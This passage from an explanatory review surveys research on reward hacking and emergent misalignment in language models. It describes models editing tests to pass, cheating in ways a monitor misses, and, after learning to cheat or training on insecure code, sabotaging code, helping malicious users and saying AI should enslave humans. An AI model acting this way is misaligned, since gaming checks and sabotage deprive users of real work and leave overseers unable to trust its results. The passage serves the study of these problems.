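These calculations assume that what a model learns about one grader carries over to the next. Tricks may also carry over, which would weaken the effect. The o3 experiment can't settle this because it followed one run and didn't vary the number of environments.

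### When cheating spreads

*Reward hacking* means scoring highly on a task without doing it in the intended way, for example by editing the tests that a program has to pass. A model can do this without seeking reward, if it has learned one cheat by rote and has no representation of a grader. A reward-seeking model can also behave impeccably, as long as it predicts that the grader will reward good behaviour.

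Learning to cheat may also change how a model behaves elsewhere. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on programming environments that Anthropic had used to train real models. It learned to cheat, as expected. It also began to cooperate with malicious users, reason about harmful goals and sabotage code, although training had not rewarded any of this.

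After RLHF with ordinary chat prompts, the model behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Presenting cheating as acceptable during training was one remedy that worked. The model still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour mostly didn't follow. This misbehaviour therefore seems to depend less on cheating itself than on whether the model has learned to treat cheating as a violation.

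Penalising the cheats a monitor detects is a less reliable remedy, because a policy may learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) let detected cheats change only a designated set of parameters, which they remove after training. This can prevent even cheats the monitor can't detect, though they have tried it only with small models and simple monitors.

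### Unintended lessons from labels

An advantage of SFT is that it never rewards a model for discovering a trick the demonstrator didn't use, so the model can copy cheating only if it is in the data. But the model also copies the demonstrator's faults. Højmark and colleagues used SFT to make their grader-pleasing test model, fine-tuning gpt-oss-120b on examples of a model acting on the grader's preferences.

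Narrow faults in the labels can also have broad effects. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with security flaws, without mentioning them. On selected questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, saying for example that AI should enslave humans. The original model never gave such answers to those questions.

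The examples could equally teach the model to write insecure code or to act against the user's interests. To separate these lessons, the researchers changed only the requests, so that users asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The labels contained the same flawed code, but the broad misbehaviour didn't appear. As with permitted cheating in reinforcement learning, the context changed what the model learned from the same act.

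A developer can read demonstrations before training on them, which isn't possible with answers a policy hasn't written yet. But reading them may not reveal every problem. Qureshi, summarising research by Owain Evans, describes how unwanted traits can pass from one model to another through training data, even after developers remove visibly bad outputs. The traits may also stay hidden until something triggers them, or appear in one student model but not another.
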